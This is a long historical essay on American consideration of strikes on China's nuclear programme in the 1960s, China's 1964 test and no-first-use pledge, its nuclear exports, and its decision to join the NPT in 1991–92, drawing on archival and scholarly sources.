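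Kennedy's government also turned to Taiwan. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek and head of his security services, visited Washington and asked for American transport and technical help for a commando raid. McGeorge Bundy told him that the United States was very interested in measures to delay the Chinese programme, but that they needed careful study. On 11 September Kennedy asked Chiang whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy wanted better intelligence first, to avoid another failure like the 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

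The following day Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, urged the Senate to approve the test ban as a "small step towards peace".

Chiang and the CIA director agreed to set up a joint group to study raids on nuclear sites. Little is known of its work, but the Joint Chiefs' agenda in November included a paper entitled "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO", about ways to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb. That autumn the Americans also directed a failed Nationalist attempt to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou. They wanted to know whether a suspected reactor there was already running, which would have ruled out an attack.

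### Talk, planning and other motives

In 1988 McGeorge Bundy dismissed these discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Joint Chiefs' attack plan and the spy flight contradict his claim about planning, and Bundy himself had raised the subject with Dobrynin and discussed a raid with Chiang at Chiang's request. His claim about intent is better supported. Nobody has produced an order to attack, and Kennedy questioned the one operation that Chiang proposed to him in detail. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy the plants. This suggests that the idea attracted Kennedy, but Foster may not be a neutral witness, because he had himself proposed an "accidental drop".

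The treaty also had strong support for reasons other than China's nuclear programme. Burr and Montford describe public alarm that began in 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Three-power negotiations on a test ban started in 1958 under President Eisenhower, who worried that the rest of the world saw Americans as warmongers. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Washington and Moscow another reason to seek an agreement. Kennedy also feared the spread of nuclear weapons in general, and in March 1963 he spoke publicly of a possible world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states.

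American conduct during and after the negotiations also suggests that the treaty was not aimed only at China. On 23 July Washington told Harriman that if the Soviets reserved their position over France, which was likely to keep testing, he should make a similar statement about China. Washington added, in a cable quoted in the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (1963), that China had already indicated it would not join. The United States therefore signed the treaty knowing that it would not bind China. Kennedy had said in January and again in June 1963 that a Chinese test would end American restraint, but the United States did not resume atmospheric testing after China exploded a bomb in October 1964, when a treaty useful only against China would have lost most of its value. Johnson was president by then, so this is only indirect evidence of what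 Kennedy had wanted.

China's charge is therefore largely true of Kennedy's motives but much less true of the treaty as a whole. Fallout was a real danger, and the treaty was not a fraud against the other countries that signed it, even though the United States wanted to stop the Chinese bomb.

### Why no attack came

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the main argument against an attack. In October 1963 he completed a 100-page study of what a Chinese bomb would mean, and concluded that the bomb would not change "the real relations of power among the major states". American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would be very unlikely to use them first unless the mainland came under serious attack. Johnson expected the bomb to bring China political influence among its neighbours, but thought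 the United States could limit this by reassuring its allies.

In April 1964 he finished a second study, in which he considered four ways to use force. An American air attack would take too many flights, and Taiwan lacked the means for an air attack of its own. There were no suitable agents already in China to carry out sabotage. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs dropped by parachute could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely.

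Johnson saw one large benefit in a successful attack, which would give India and perhaps Japan less reason to build their own bombs. But the attack might miss undiscovered plants, and China would probably rebuild underground within four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Critics would take an unprovoked attack as proof of American "unwillingness to accept the existence of Communist China as a major world actor". The Chinese ambassador had made much the same complaint in Warsaw the previous summer.

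Rusk liked Johnson's analysis and sent a short version to President Johnson in the spring of 1964, but the analysis did not persuade everyone. McGeorge Bundy thought that a summary of it "defused the issue too much". As late as October 1964, the Pentagon's international security office, assuming that Chinese forces would grow rapidly, warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans, according to Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

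On 15 September 1964, Rusk, Bundy, the secretary of defense and the CIA director agreed that it was better to let China test than for the United States to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They would consider striking the nuclear plants only if the United States and China were already fighting. They also proposed asking Moscow once more about a joint warning or even joint military action, and the president approved. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted and that it had no importance for either superpower.

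President Johnson was then campaigning as the peace candidate against the more hawkish Barry Goldwater, which gave him good reason to avoid a crisis with China. Burr and Richelson consider the election's influence impossible to measure, since he authorised the approach to Moscow anyway. The election also cannot explain why he held back after winning it. He wanted to keep the fighting in Vietnam from becoming a war with China, and still did when he escalated it in 1965. The lack of a Soviet partner probably mattered more, because the Joint Chiefs had said from the start that attacking without one would be far more dangerous. Robert Johnson's work also gave the president reason to think he could live with a nuclear-armed China.

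### The test of 16 October 1964

China exploded its first nuclear device at three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964, at Lop Nur in the far west of the country. The State Department had announced on 29 September that a test might come soon, hoping to lessen its effect. On 15 October, the CIA's scientists reported that a test could occur at any time but would probably take place within six to eight months.

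China's first bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected it to use plutonium. Plutonium is made in a reactor, while uranium for a bomb must be enriched until the rare fissile form, uranium-235, makes up about 90 per cent of it. The analysts expected plutonium because enrichment is laborious, a first bomb needs less plutonium than uranium, and the earlier nuclear powers had all begun with plutonium. When a spy plane photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in March 1963, they took it for a plutonium reactor and based their forecasts on how long it would need to make enough for a bomb.

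They also knew about a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but estimated that it had room for only 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to produce material for weapons. Robert Johnson thought it might never be finished. In fact, Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964. American aircraft flying from Japan collected debris from the test, and on 20 October Seaborg told the cabinet that, "to our surprise", it showed that the bomb had used uranium.

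This error matters for judging the raids that the Americans had considered. Baotou processed uranium for later enrichment, so an attack there might have delayed China, but there was no plutonium supply to destroy. Johnson was right to warn about gaps in American intelligence, even though he had misjudged Lanzhou himself.

### The Chinese statement

China announced the test the same day. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), the government said it was "forced to conduct nuclear tests" by a growing American threat, citing American nuclear submarines in Japan and the Taiwan Strait, the multilateral force, and several dozen underground tests since the PTBT. The statement mentions the Soviet Union mainly as one of the treaty's three signatories, although China had quarrelled bitterly with Moscow and could no longer rely on its protection. Its account of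 China's security is therefore incomplete, but the American threat was real. China did not know how far Washington had gone in planning attacks on Chinese nuclear plants. Those plans would have strengthened China's case, but they cannot have prompted the programme, because China had begun it more than nine years before the test.

The Chinese government said it aimed to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It argued that countries with the bomb were "very haughty" towards those without it, but would be less so once their opponents had it too. Nuclear threats would then lose force and complete prohibition would become more likely. But the powers that already faced one another with nuclear weapons had not given them up, and a Chinese bomb could give India and Japan a reason to want their own. Under the government's argument, the test was a claim to equal standing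 as well as a means of defence. The government added that "the Chinese people can be trusted". A year earlier, Kennedy had warned about irresponsible countries acquiring the bomb.

China then pledged that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons, which was the origin of its no-first-use policy. The pledge had no exceptions, even for a conventional invasion, did not depend on other countries making the same promise, and included no means of verification. China gave up little by making it in 1964, when it had a single tested design and no missiles that could reach the United States, and a threat to strike first would have invited an American attack on its few nuclear sites. China could accept this form of restraint because it left the country free to test and build weapons while it caught up.

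China's last proposal was another world summit on the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. In 1963 it had asked for four first steps. Now the only first step it asked for was a promise by existing and future nuclear powers not to use the weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or one another. The government said it understood the wish of peace-loving countries to halt all tests, but it no longer included a test ban among its immediate measures.

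### Reaction abroad and the question of recognition

Within hours of the test, President Johnson played down the danger and reaffirmed American commitments to defend Asian allies. American officials found the world's reaction "relatively restrained". In some Asian countries with large Chinese populations, people even took pride in an Asian achievement. Taiwan was the exception. Chiang Kai-shek told a senior CIA official that Asians were "disturbed and scared" and asked for the means to destroy the mainland's nuclear plants, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Washington offered him only reassurance. Intelligence reports from India and Japan suggested that leaders there were considering their own nuclear programmes, as Robert Johnson had feared.

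The test raised China's prestige but did not bring immediate recognition from the United States. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs had predicted that a Chinese bomb would create "stronger pressure for the full acceptance of Communist China", as Burr notes, and American diplomats soon found support for keeping Beijing out of the United Nations "eroding". But Rusk argued that admitting China would encourage it to push further into Southeast Asia, and Beijing did not get China's UN seat until 1971. France had recognised Beijing in January 1964, nine months before the test, so China did not need the bomb to gain recognition from a Western power.

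The test had a quicker effect on American thinking about arms control. In late 1963 Rusk had said that the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement was "95%" due to China, and the Soviet foreign minister had told Kennedy that such an agreement would make China's political position more difficult. After October 1964 a treaty could no longer keep China from getting the bomb. In January 1965 a committee that President Johnson had appointed to study proliferation advised him to re-examine policy towards China and encourage it to take part in arms control. Johnson did not immediately act on this advice. The test came early enough for China to qualify later as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

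## 1965 to 1990: from rejecting the NPT to taking seats in nuclear institutions

China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state when the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, but it did not join for almost 24 years. Unlike the PTBT, the NPT did not threaten China's ability to build a bomb, and a desire for status should have led it to join.

### The case against the treaty

In June 1966, before the NPT was finished, China announced that it would under no circumstances take part in the PTBT or any disarmament conference, according to *Limited Test Ban* (Press, 1966), a news agency report from Tokyo. The American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use pledge in connection with the test ban. China had been calling for such pledges since 1964, but the People's Daily described this one as a fraud designed to draw China into the PTBT.

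The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968, and the People's Daily attacked it the next day. The newspaper called the treaty "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states" (Medeiros 2002, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*). Its commentator complained mainly of inequality. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons, while other countries gave up the right to build any, even in self-defence. The commentator cited a Chinese saying that magistrates may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps. The two powers had not even promised not to use nuclear weapons against the countries that signed.

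The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had offered protection to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Letter dated 12 June 1968* (1968) is a catalogue record of a draft resolution on the NPT that the three governments sent to the Security Council that day. This draft was probably the offer that the People's Daily attacked. The newspaper said such guarantees would turn other countries into protectorates and extend an American and Soviet nuclear umbrella to India and other neighbours of China.

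The charge of inequality was accurate. The NPT contained no promise of non-use, which China had made to every country in 1964. The offer of protection was less sinister than the People's Daily suggested, since a country such as India had reason to fear a Chinese attack. The newspaper also did not mention that China would join the treaty as one of the privileged nuclear-weapon states.

Tanzania, which had no nuclear weapons, also objected to the NPT. Zhou Enlai spoke of "nuclear colonialism" on 18 June at a banquet in Beijing for Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere. Three days later Nyerere told his hosts that he had not come to ask for a Chinese nuclear umbrella, and that Tanzania had neither the ability nor the wish to make nuclear weapons. He opposed the treaty because it did not require the nuclear powers to stop making nuclear weapons or to destroy those they had.

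Solidarity with Third World countries cannot fully explain why China held out against the NPT. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, attributes China's resistance to its stand with these countries against the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly, and Chinese leaders did describe their policy this way. But many Third World governments came to accept the treaty, although it placed heavier duties on them than it would have placed on China.

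### What China said about other countries' bombs

Before it had a bomb, China sometimes welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. Zhou said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had them. A government statement of August 1963 was more selective, saying that the weapons endangered peace in imperialist hands but helped it in socialist hands. At the time, China was defending its own right to build a bomb.

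China became more cautious after its 1964 test. Chen Yi told reporters in 1965 that China would help other countries with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly refused such help to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, in the late 1960s and to Libya in 1970. The People's Daily had predicted in 1968 that more countries would break the nuclear monopoly, but in interviews in the early 1970s Zhou said he was worried that Japan, one of the most likely candidates, would acquire nuclear weapons.

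Chinese officials defended their opposition to the NPT by arguing that vertical proliferation, the growth of existing nuclear arsenals, caused horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. American threats had driven China to seek a bomb in the 1950s, so other countries would do the same until the superpowers disarmed. Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, was still making this argument in 1985, when he called a concern with horizontal proliferation alone "one-sided".

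The argument fits China's own history fairly well, but, as Medeiros points out, it also placed all responsibility on the two superpowers. China's arsenal gave India a reason to want one, and India's explosion of a nuclear device in 1974 gave Pakistan a reason as well.

### The Cultural Revolution, Taiwan and the Soviet threat

The NPT also reached China during the Cultural Revolution, the mass campaign Mao had launched in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the party and the state. The People's Daily presented the treaty as part of an American and Soviet effort to hold back revolution worldwide. An official who recommended joining would have taken a serious personal risk.

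Taipei had also signed the treaty in China's name. Beijing could probably still have joined, but only alongside a rival government that claimed to represent the same country.

Beijing was soon close to war with the Soviet Union as well. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. Six years earlier, Kennedy had sounded out Khrushchev about action against the same programme. This time the United States did not encourage the idea, and the Soviet Union never attacked the plants.

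The Soviet threat probably hardened China's refusal to join the NPT, but it cannot have caused it, because China had denounced the treaty nine months before the fighting began. The Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty and had offered to protect countries without nuclear weapons, and now it was hinting at an attack on China, which had only a few. The threat also gave Chinese leaders a strong reason to improve relations with the United States, which later became the main foreign influence on China's non-proliferation policy.

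### Cheap commitments after 1971

Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971, along with permanent membership and a veto in the Security Council. Taipei's signature on the NPT now mattered much less. Beijing still waited another 20 years to join the treaty, which suggests that lack of recognition had not been the main obstacle. In 1978, Chinese leaders were still calling the treaty a conspiracy to preserve the nuclear monopoly.

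China began to accept smaller commitments. In August 1973 it signed a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. This put into a treaty what its no-first-use pledge already implied, and it applied to a region where China had no forces.

In 1978 China took part in the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, 12 years after it ruled out all disarmament conferences. The session turned the negotiating body in Geneva into the 40-member Conference on Disarmament. China supported the change because the chair would rotate among the members, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had dominated the old body. It took its seat in 1980. Membership did not commit China to anything, since it could block any text it disliked, but its diplomats now had to take positions on subjects they had been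 able to ignore, such as a ban on chemical weapons.

China held its last nuclear test in the atmosphere in October 1980, and in March 1986 it announced that it would hold no more. It never joined the PTBT, but this promise brought its conduct into line with the treaty's main rule. China gave up little by making the promise, because it had first tested underground in 1969 and no longer needed open-air tests as it had in 1963. By 1986 it had gone more than five years without one. Because the promise was unilateral, China also avoided the PTBT's unequal rules on amendments.

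### Reactors, safeguards and the pledge of 1984

China next made commitments about its exports, largely because it wanted nuclear power stations. Deng Xiaoping, who became China's dominant leader in the late 1970s, aimed to quadruple national output in 20 years, but factories were already idle for lack of electricity. The government hoped to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but could not design or build the reactors alone. Its nuclear industry also employed 100,000 to 150,000 people who had worked almost entirely for the military and now needed civilian work.

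American companies had the technology and were eager to sell it, but American law required the two governments to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement first. Talks began in the autumn of 1981 and stalled the following year, mainly because China would not place its own nuclear exports under international safeguards. In 1983 China applied to join the IAEA. When the agency accepted the application that October, Chinese officials announced that China would now export nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes and only under IAEA safeguards, and that buyers could not pass them on without its consent.

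The Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, went further in a toast at the White House in January 1984. "We do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation," he said, adding that China did not engage in it or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Chinese officials told the Americans privately that China had given up Mao's support for selective proliferation. The Americans noticed that Zhao had spoken only of the present. A year later Li Peng, a vice-premier, said that China had no intention of helping non-nuclear countries develop nuclear weapons "either at present or in the future".

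Joining the IAEA required little of China, since membership does not oblige a nuclear-weapon state to open its plants to inspectors. In 1985 China volunteered to place some of its civilian plants under safeguards, which did not harm its weapons programme. The export policy required a greater sacrifice, because some foreign buyers had come to China to avoid inspection. China still wrote safeguards and the consent rule into nuclear agreements with Brazil and Argentina in late 1984 and early 1985, although it had refused the same terms from the United States at the start of their talks.

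American negotiators also urged China to join the NPT. China refused, although Zhao promised in a toast much of what the treaty required of a nuclear-weapon state. Medeiros argues that joining would have broken too openly with Mao's policies while Deng was still consolidating power and pushing through disputed economic reforms. If so, domestic politics had become a greater obstacle than the treaty's terms.

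Medeiros gives American bargaining much of the credit for China's pledges of 1983 to 1985. The timing supports this, since China accepted safeguards on its exports soon after talks with the United States had broken down over them. But China was also negotiating nuclear agreements with France and Britain, which also expected minimum export controls. China had decided to go to Geneva before the American talks began, so the United States cannot have started the whole process.

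China made the pledges the Americans wanted but did not get American reactors. The two governments initialled a nuclear cooperation agreement in April 1984 and signed it in July 1985. Congress approved it that December on condition that the president certify China's record on non-proliferation. Reagan was unwilling to do so, mainly because of Pakistan, and the agreement was not implemented.

### What China sold, and to whom

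China's nuclear exports in the 1980s went to several countries that had, or seemed to want, nuclear weapons. The table leaves out Pakistan, where China's help and the evidence for it were both of a different kind.

| Buyer | Reported supplies | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Uranium concentrate, uranium hexafluoride, uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and heavy water, in the early 1980s | None |
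| Brazil | About 200 kg of uranium enriched to between 3 and 20 per cent, in the early 1980s | None |
| South Africa | Low-enriched uranium, uranium hexafluoride and 60 tonnes of heavy water | None |
| India | 130 to 250 tonnes of heavy water, 1982 to 1987 | None |
| Algeria | A research reactor of 10 to 15 megawatts, under an agreement of February 1983 | None until Algeria agreed to them in 1991 |
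| Iran | Training, help with uranium exploration and small research reactors, after an agreement of June 1985 | Yes |

Uranium enters an enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium.

Some of these reports are better supported than others. China acknowledged the Algerian reactor, and the American government described the Iranian projects in an unclassified report to Congress. That report found no direct proliferation risk in the small reactors. For Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and India, Medeiros relies mainly on the American analyst Leonard Spector, and the wide range for India shows that some of the figures are estimates. It is even less certain what the buyers did with the material.

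Profit explains most of these sales better than strategy does. China's government was cutting its support for the nuclear industry, which needed foreign currency. Export companies negotiated their own contracts, and the central government rarely examined them. Many deals went through commercial middlemen, who may not have told the Chinese sellers that the goods would end up in Argentina or South Africa. It is hard to see a strategic purpose in supplying heavy water to India, China's rival, which Medeiros thinks probably used it in reactors that produced plutonium for its weapons.

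The Algerian reactor became a public scandal in 1991, after American satellites spotted it in the desert. The Chinese government pointed out that it had made the agreement before it joined the IAEA and adopted its safeguards policy, and that Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. This defence was legally coherent, but China had worked on the reactor for about three years after telling the world that it exported only under safeguards. The American charge of secrecy was weaker, because in late 1988 Chinese officials had given a copy of the contract to the American ambassador for non-proliferation, whose office failed to pass it on to the rest of the government.

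### Pakistan

China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme for political reasons. The firmest evidence from the time is a secret State Department intelligence assessment of June 1983, which the American government later released. Its analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan try to develop a nuclear weapons capability. They believed the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material and "possibly also nuclear device design". In reports in the 1990s, the American government stated more firmly that China had substantially helped Pakistan to develop nuclear explosives before China joined the NPT.

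Some of the best-known details have weaker support. Medeiros infers from American intelligence and other reports that China probably gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. In 1984 the New York Times published a leak that traced the design to China's fourth nuclear test, in 1966. The date of the original bargain is largely guesswork. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's former leader, told the country's supreme court that his greatest achievement was an agreement he concluded in June 1976 after 11 years of negotiation. He did not say what it was about or name the other party, though he had been in China that month. Chinese leaders denied throughout the 1980s that they were helping anyone build nuclear weapons.

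Soon after Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, American officials learned that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, the plant where Pakistan was enriching uranium for weapons. China described the visit as information gathering under a long-standing technical exchange. This may have been partly true, since Pakistan had gas centrifuges based on designs stolen from a European consortium, while China still used an older, less efficient enrichment method and had decided only in 1983 to develop its own centrifuges. The Chinese visitors may have learned as much as they taught. Even so, a technical exchange with a weapons plant was hard to reconcile with what Zhao had said in Washington a few months earlier.

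China had a strong motive for helping Pakistan, its oldest friend in the region. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and was close to the Soviet Union. The political scientist John Garver, whom Medeiros quotes, argues that a Pakistani bomb would restore the balance of power in South Asia and make China less likely to have to choose one day between fighting India on Pakistan's behalf and watching Pakistan submit.

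If China had belonged to the NPT, helping Pakistan to build a bomb would have violated Article I, and the unsafeguarded sales to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and India would have violated Article III. This gave China a practical reason to stay out of the treaty in the 1970s and early 1980s, though it never mentioned this reason publicly. It cannot be why China refused the treaty in 1968, because China was then turning away countries that asked for help with a bomb.

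### The first arms control specialists

The Chinese diplomats who dealt with disarmament had almost no say over these exports. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry, which made the sales, also managed relations with the IAEA and ran its own mission in Vienna. In the mid-1980s it did not consult the Foreign Ministry about its foreign contracts. None of the Foreign Ministry's disarmament experts took part in the nuclear talks with the United States.

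China had very few arms control experts. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with about five officials, who knew something about international organisations but were new to arms control. It posted small teams to Geneva and New York, and in 1983 it created the post of disarmament ambassador for Qian Jiadong. Qian had no background in the subject, but he had been Zhou Enlai's secretary and had the confidence of senior political and military leaders. His staff followed the debates and sent the working papers to Beijing, which needed people to read them and draft replies.

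The Foreign Ministry turned to the defence industry for technical help. An information centre that studied foreign weapons formed an arms control group of three to five people in 1983 and began sending staff to Geneva in rotation. The army's General Staff had started sending its intelligence officers there in about 1982. In 1986, an institute attached to the General Staff published China's first openly available book on arms control, whose editors had all spent time at the Geneva conference. At the National Defence University, Pan Zhenqiang, who had served in Geneva and studied at Stanford, made arms control part of his institute's research.

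These people's first large subject was the American plan for a missile shield in space, which President Reagan announced in 1983. A shield that stopped Soviet missiles would stop China's much smaller force more easily. Zhuang Qubing, a researcher at a Foreign Ministry institute, wrote an internal study of the plan for Zhao, and his arguments became the basis of China's official position. In October 1986 more than 50 specialists met in Beidaihe for the first large Chinese conference on arms control, but no one from the nuclear weapons laboratories gave a paper.

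China's weapons laboratories began to work on arms control towards the end of the 1980s. The country's main weapons research academy, in Sichuan province, took up technical questions such as verification. Its Beijing branch, which designs and models warheads, studied questions involving both physics and policy, such as the scope of a possible test ban. In 1988 the Beijing branch helped to organise a seminar with an Italian-based school on disarmament. The seminar gave Chinese specialists their first sustained contact with foreign ones.

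Medeiros describes this growth as mostly a reaction to outside demands, since China took seats in international bodies and then needed people to fill them. The specialists can hardly have caused the turn of 1983 to 1985, because there were too few of them and other ministries were handling the nuclear talks. But by the late 1980s China had officials, officers and scientists who knew what the treaties required, and some of them began to question its position on the NPT.

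That position had changed little since 1984, when Zhao told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that the treaty was discriminatory but that China did not favour, encourage or take part in proliferation. China still held it at the end of the decade, but a closed debate had begun inside the government in late 1987 or early 1988. Some officials argued that China had already promised nearly everything the NPT required, so it would give up nothing by joining and its only remaining objections were ideological. China's declared policy did come close to the treaty's terms, but its exports did not yet, because it was still building the reactor in Algeria without safeguards.

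## 1991 to 1992: the decision to join the NPT

The closed debate over the NPT ended in the summer of 1991. On 10 August, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to join. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, approved the decision on 29 December. China acceded on 9 March 1992 as the treaty's 144th member, by CGTN's count. The Chinese government has not opened its records of the decision, so the evidence for its motives comes mainly from the timing, foreign diplomats and one Chinese ambassador's later recollections.

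### The Algerian reactor

China's assurances about its nuclear exports were already in doubt in the spring of 1991, when the American press reported on the reactor it was building in Algeria. The reactor stood far from any town, and no power lines led away from it. Its cooling towers looked too large for its declared output, so American officials suspected that it was bigger than declared and could make more plutonium. But according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), which summarises a conversation between a British and a French official on 8 May 1991, Algeria's climate and a different technology might account for the towers' size.

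China first denied the reports. On 30 April the Foreign Ministry published a detailed defence, unusual for it at the time, and announced that Algeria would soon discuss safeguards with the IAEA. Two days later Algeria's ambassador in Washington promised that inspectors could visit the reactor once it was finished. This settled the dispute over the reactor but did not restore confidence in China's promises. Senator Joseph Biden said that China was "rapidly becoming a rogue elephant among the community of nations". Chinese officials suspected the Americans of using non-proliferation to keep competitors out of the nuclear market.

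Since 1983 China had given other governments verbal pledges instead of joining the NPT. The Algerian affair made those pledges less credible. In this case, membership would have required little more than Algeria had just conceded. The affair also showed that a single export contract could damage China's foreign relations, and it may have hastened new internal rules that gave the Foreign Ministry a role in reviewing large nuclear exports.

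### France changes course

France had stayed out of the treaty for reasons close to China's. Cabanel (1992), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that France had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and considered that the NPT discriminated against countries without them and endorsed the monopoly of those that had them. But France had also promised in June 1968 to behave "exactly" like the states that joined, according to an introduction to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968). China made no such promise at the time. France's planned nuclear sales to South Africa and Pakistan still attracted foreign attention, after which it set up a council of ministers in 1976 to supervise nuclear exports.

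On 3 June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced an arms control plan in which France declared that it had decided in principle to sign the NPT. Less than a month earlier, his government had still been choosing between joining at once and waiting until 1994, according to the NonPro Archive summary. One of its concerns was France's isolation within the European Community, whose members were moving towards a common foreign policy. Claire Tréan, a security specialist at Le Monde quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991), expected the decision to put "no new constraint on France" and to make French talk of disarmament more credible. Cabanel called it an essentially political gesture.

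France's decision left China as the only recognised nuclear-weapon state, and the only permanent member of the UN Security Council, outside the treaty. This was more embarrassing in 1991 than it would have been earlier. The French plan, sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 3 June 1991 from the Charge d'affaires a.i* (Rochereau de la Sabliere, 1991), gave the Security Council the role of supporting and coordinating non-proliferation policy, and called on its permanent members to set an example. The five were about to meet in Paris to discuss restraint in arms sales, and China would be the only one there that had not accepted the main treaty on nuclear weapons.

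Other developing countries that had stayed outside the treaty were also joining it. Tanzania, whose president had criticised the NPT in Beijing in 1968, deposited its accession in Washington in June 1991, according to the American list in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Zambia had done so in May, and South Africa followed in July. China could still call the treaty unequal, but it could less easily refuse to join on behalf of developing countries when they were joining themselves.

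Mitterrand may have affected the timing of China's change of policy, but he cannot have started it, because Chinese officials had already been arguing about the NPT for more than three years. In June, the month of his announcement, China told the United States that it was reviewing its position, and Li spoke to Kaifu ten weeks after the announcement. China then joined before France, which did not accede until 3 August 1992, and so avoided being the last of the five.

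### Isolation, sanctions and the Japanese visit

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed large numbers of people while suppressing pro-democracy demonstrations in Beijing. Western governments and Japan imposed sanctions and stopped most high-level visits. Kaifu was the first head of government of a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing after the killings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, and his visit restored normal relations between China and Japan.

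Li had chosen his audience well, because Japan was the only country to have suffered nuclear attack and, as Kaifu's spokesman reminded reporters, had long urged governments outside the treaty to sign it. The announcement gave Kaifu a success to take home from a visit that many people would have considered premature. Li also told him that China was making a conscious effort to improve relations with its neighbours, and on the day Kaifu arrived, China and Vietnam published a joint statement about ending their long quarrel. Li said that the purpose of China's membership was to help abolish nuclear weapons, but he did not explain how it would do so.

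British officials believed that foreign pressure had helped. In a confidential letter to Japan at the end of 1991, kept in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Political relations between Hong Kong, Japan and China* (1991), they wrote that such pressure "already seems to have brought some dividends" and acknowledged that Japan had been very active. The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the British were being polite to a partner and still described China's willingness to join the NPT as only "apparent". They also complained that China had refused to take part in a UN vote on a register of arms transfers. China wanted better relations with these governments, but it did not accept every limit they proposed.

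The United States had more ways to apply pressure than Japan did. It had never put its 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China into effect, and in June 1991 it penalised two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. Congress was debating whether China should keep its most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese goods ordinary tariff rates and came up for renewal every year. Also in June, US Under-Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew visited Beijing, largely to persuade China to join the NPT. In a July text included in the FCO's *Most favoured nation status for China impact on Hong Kong* (1991), the American government said the balance between sanctions and cooperation would depend on China's behaviour, and welcomed the Chinese review.

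The threat to trade was serious but probably did not decide the matter. In a letter of 28 August in the same FCO file, the British embassy in Beijing wrote that the Chinese were unlikely to worry about the 1992 vote on their trade status until much nearer the time. This concerned the following year's vote, so the 1991 debate may still have influenced Li. China's reward for joining was also modest. The nuclear cooperation agreement remained unused, and when the United States lifted the penalties on the two companies in March 1992, it did so in return for a separate promise about missile exports.

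### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Sha Zukang, who became one of China's chief arms control negotiators in the 1990s, gave another explanation in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), saying that China changed its position "because the trend was very clear". In his account, the two superpowers and their alliances had begun to agree on real reductions, and a country as large as China had to at least show willingness, even if it kept some of its objections. Sha did not mention the sanctions imposed after 1989, but as a retired Chinese ambassador he had little reason to credit them with the change.

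The timing is consistent with his account. On 31 July 1991, ten days before Li's announcement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. By Cabanel's figures, it would reduce American warheads from 11,714 to 9,480 and Soviet warheads from 10,741 to 7,610. Both countries would still have far more than China, so the treaty fell far short of China's demands, but it weakened the old Chinese charge that the superpowers wanted to disarm everyone except themselves.

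The Soviet threat had receded before then. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited Beijing in May 1989 and ended the long quarrel between the two governments. China could then join a treaty that Moscow had helped to write without appearing to give way to an enemy. The collapse of the Soviet Union came too late to explain China's decision in principle to join, because Li spoke to Kaifu nine days before the attempted coup in Moscow. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, four days before the Standing Committee voted.

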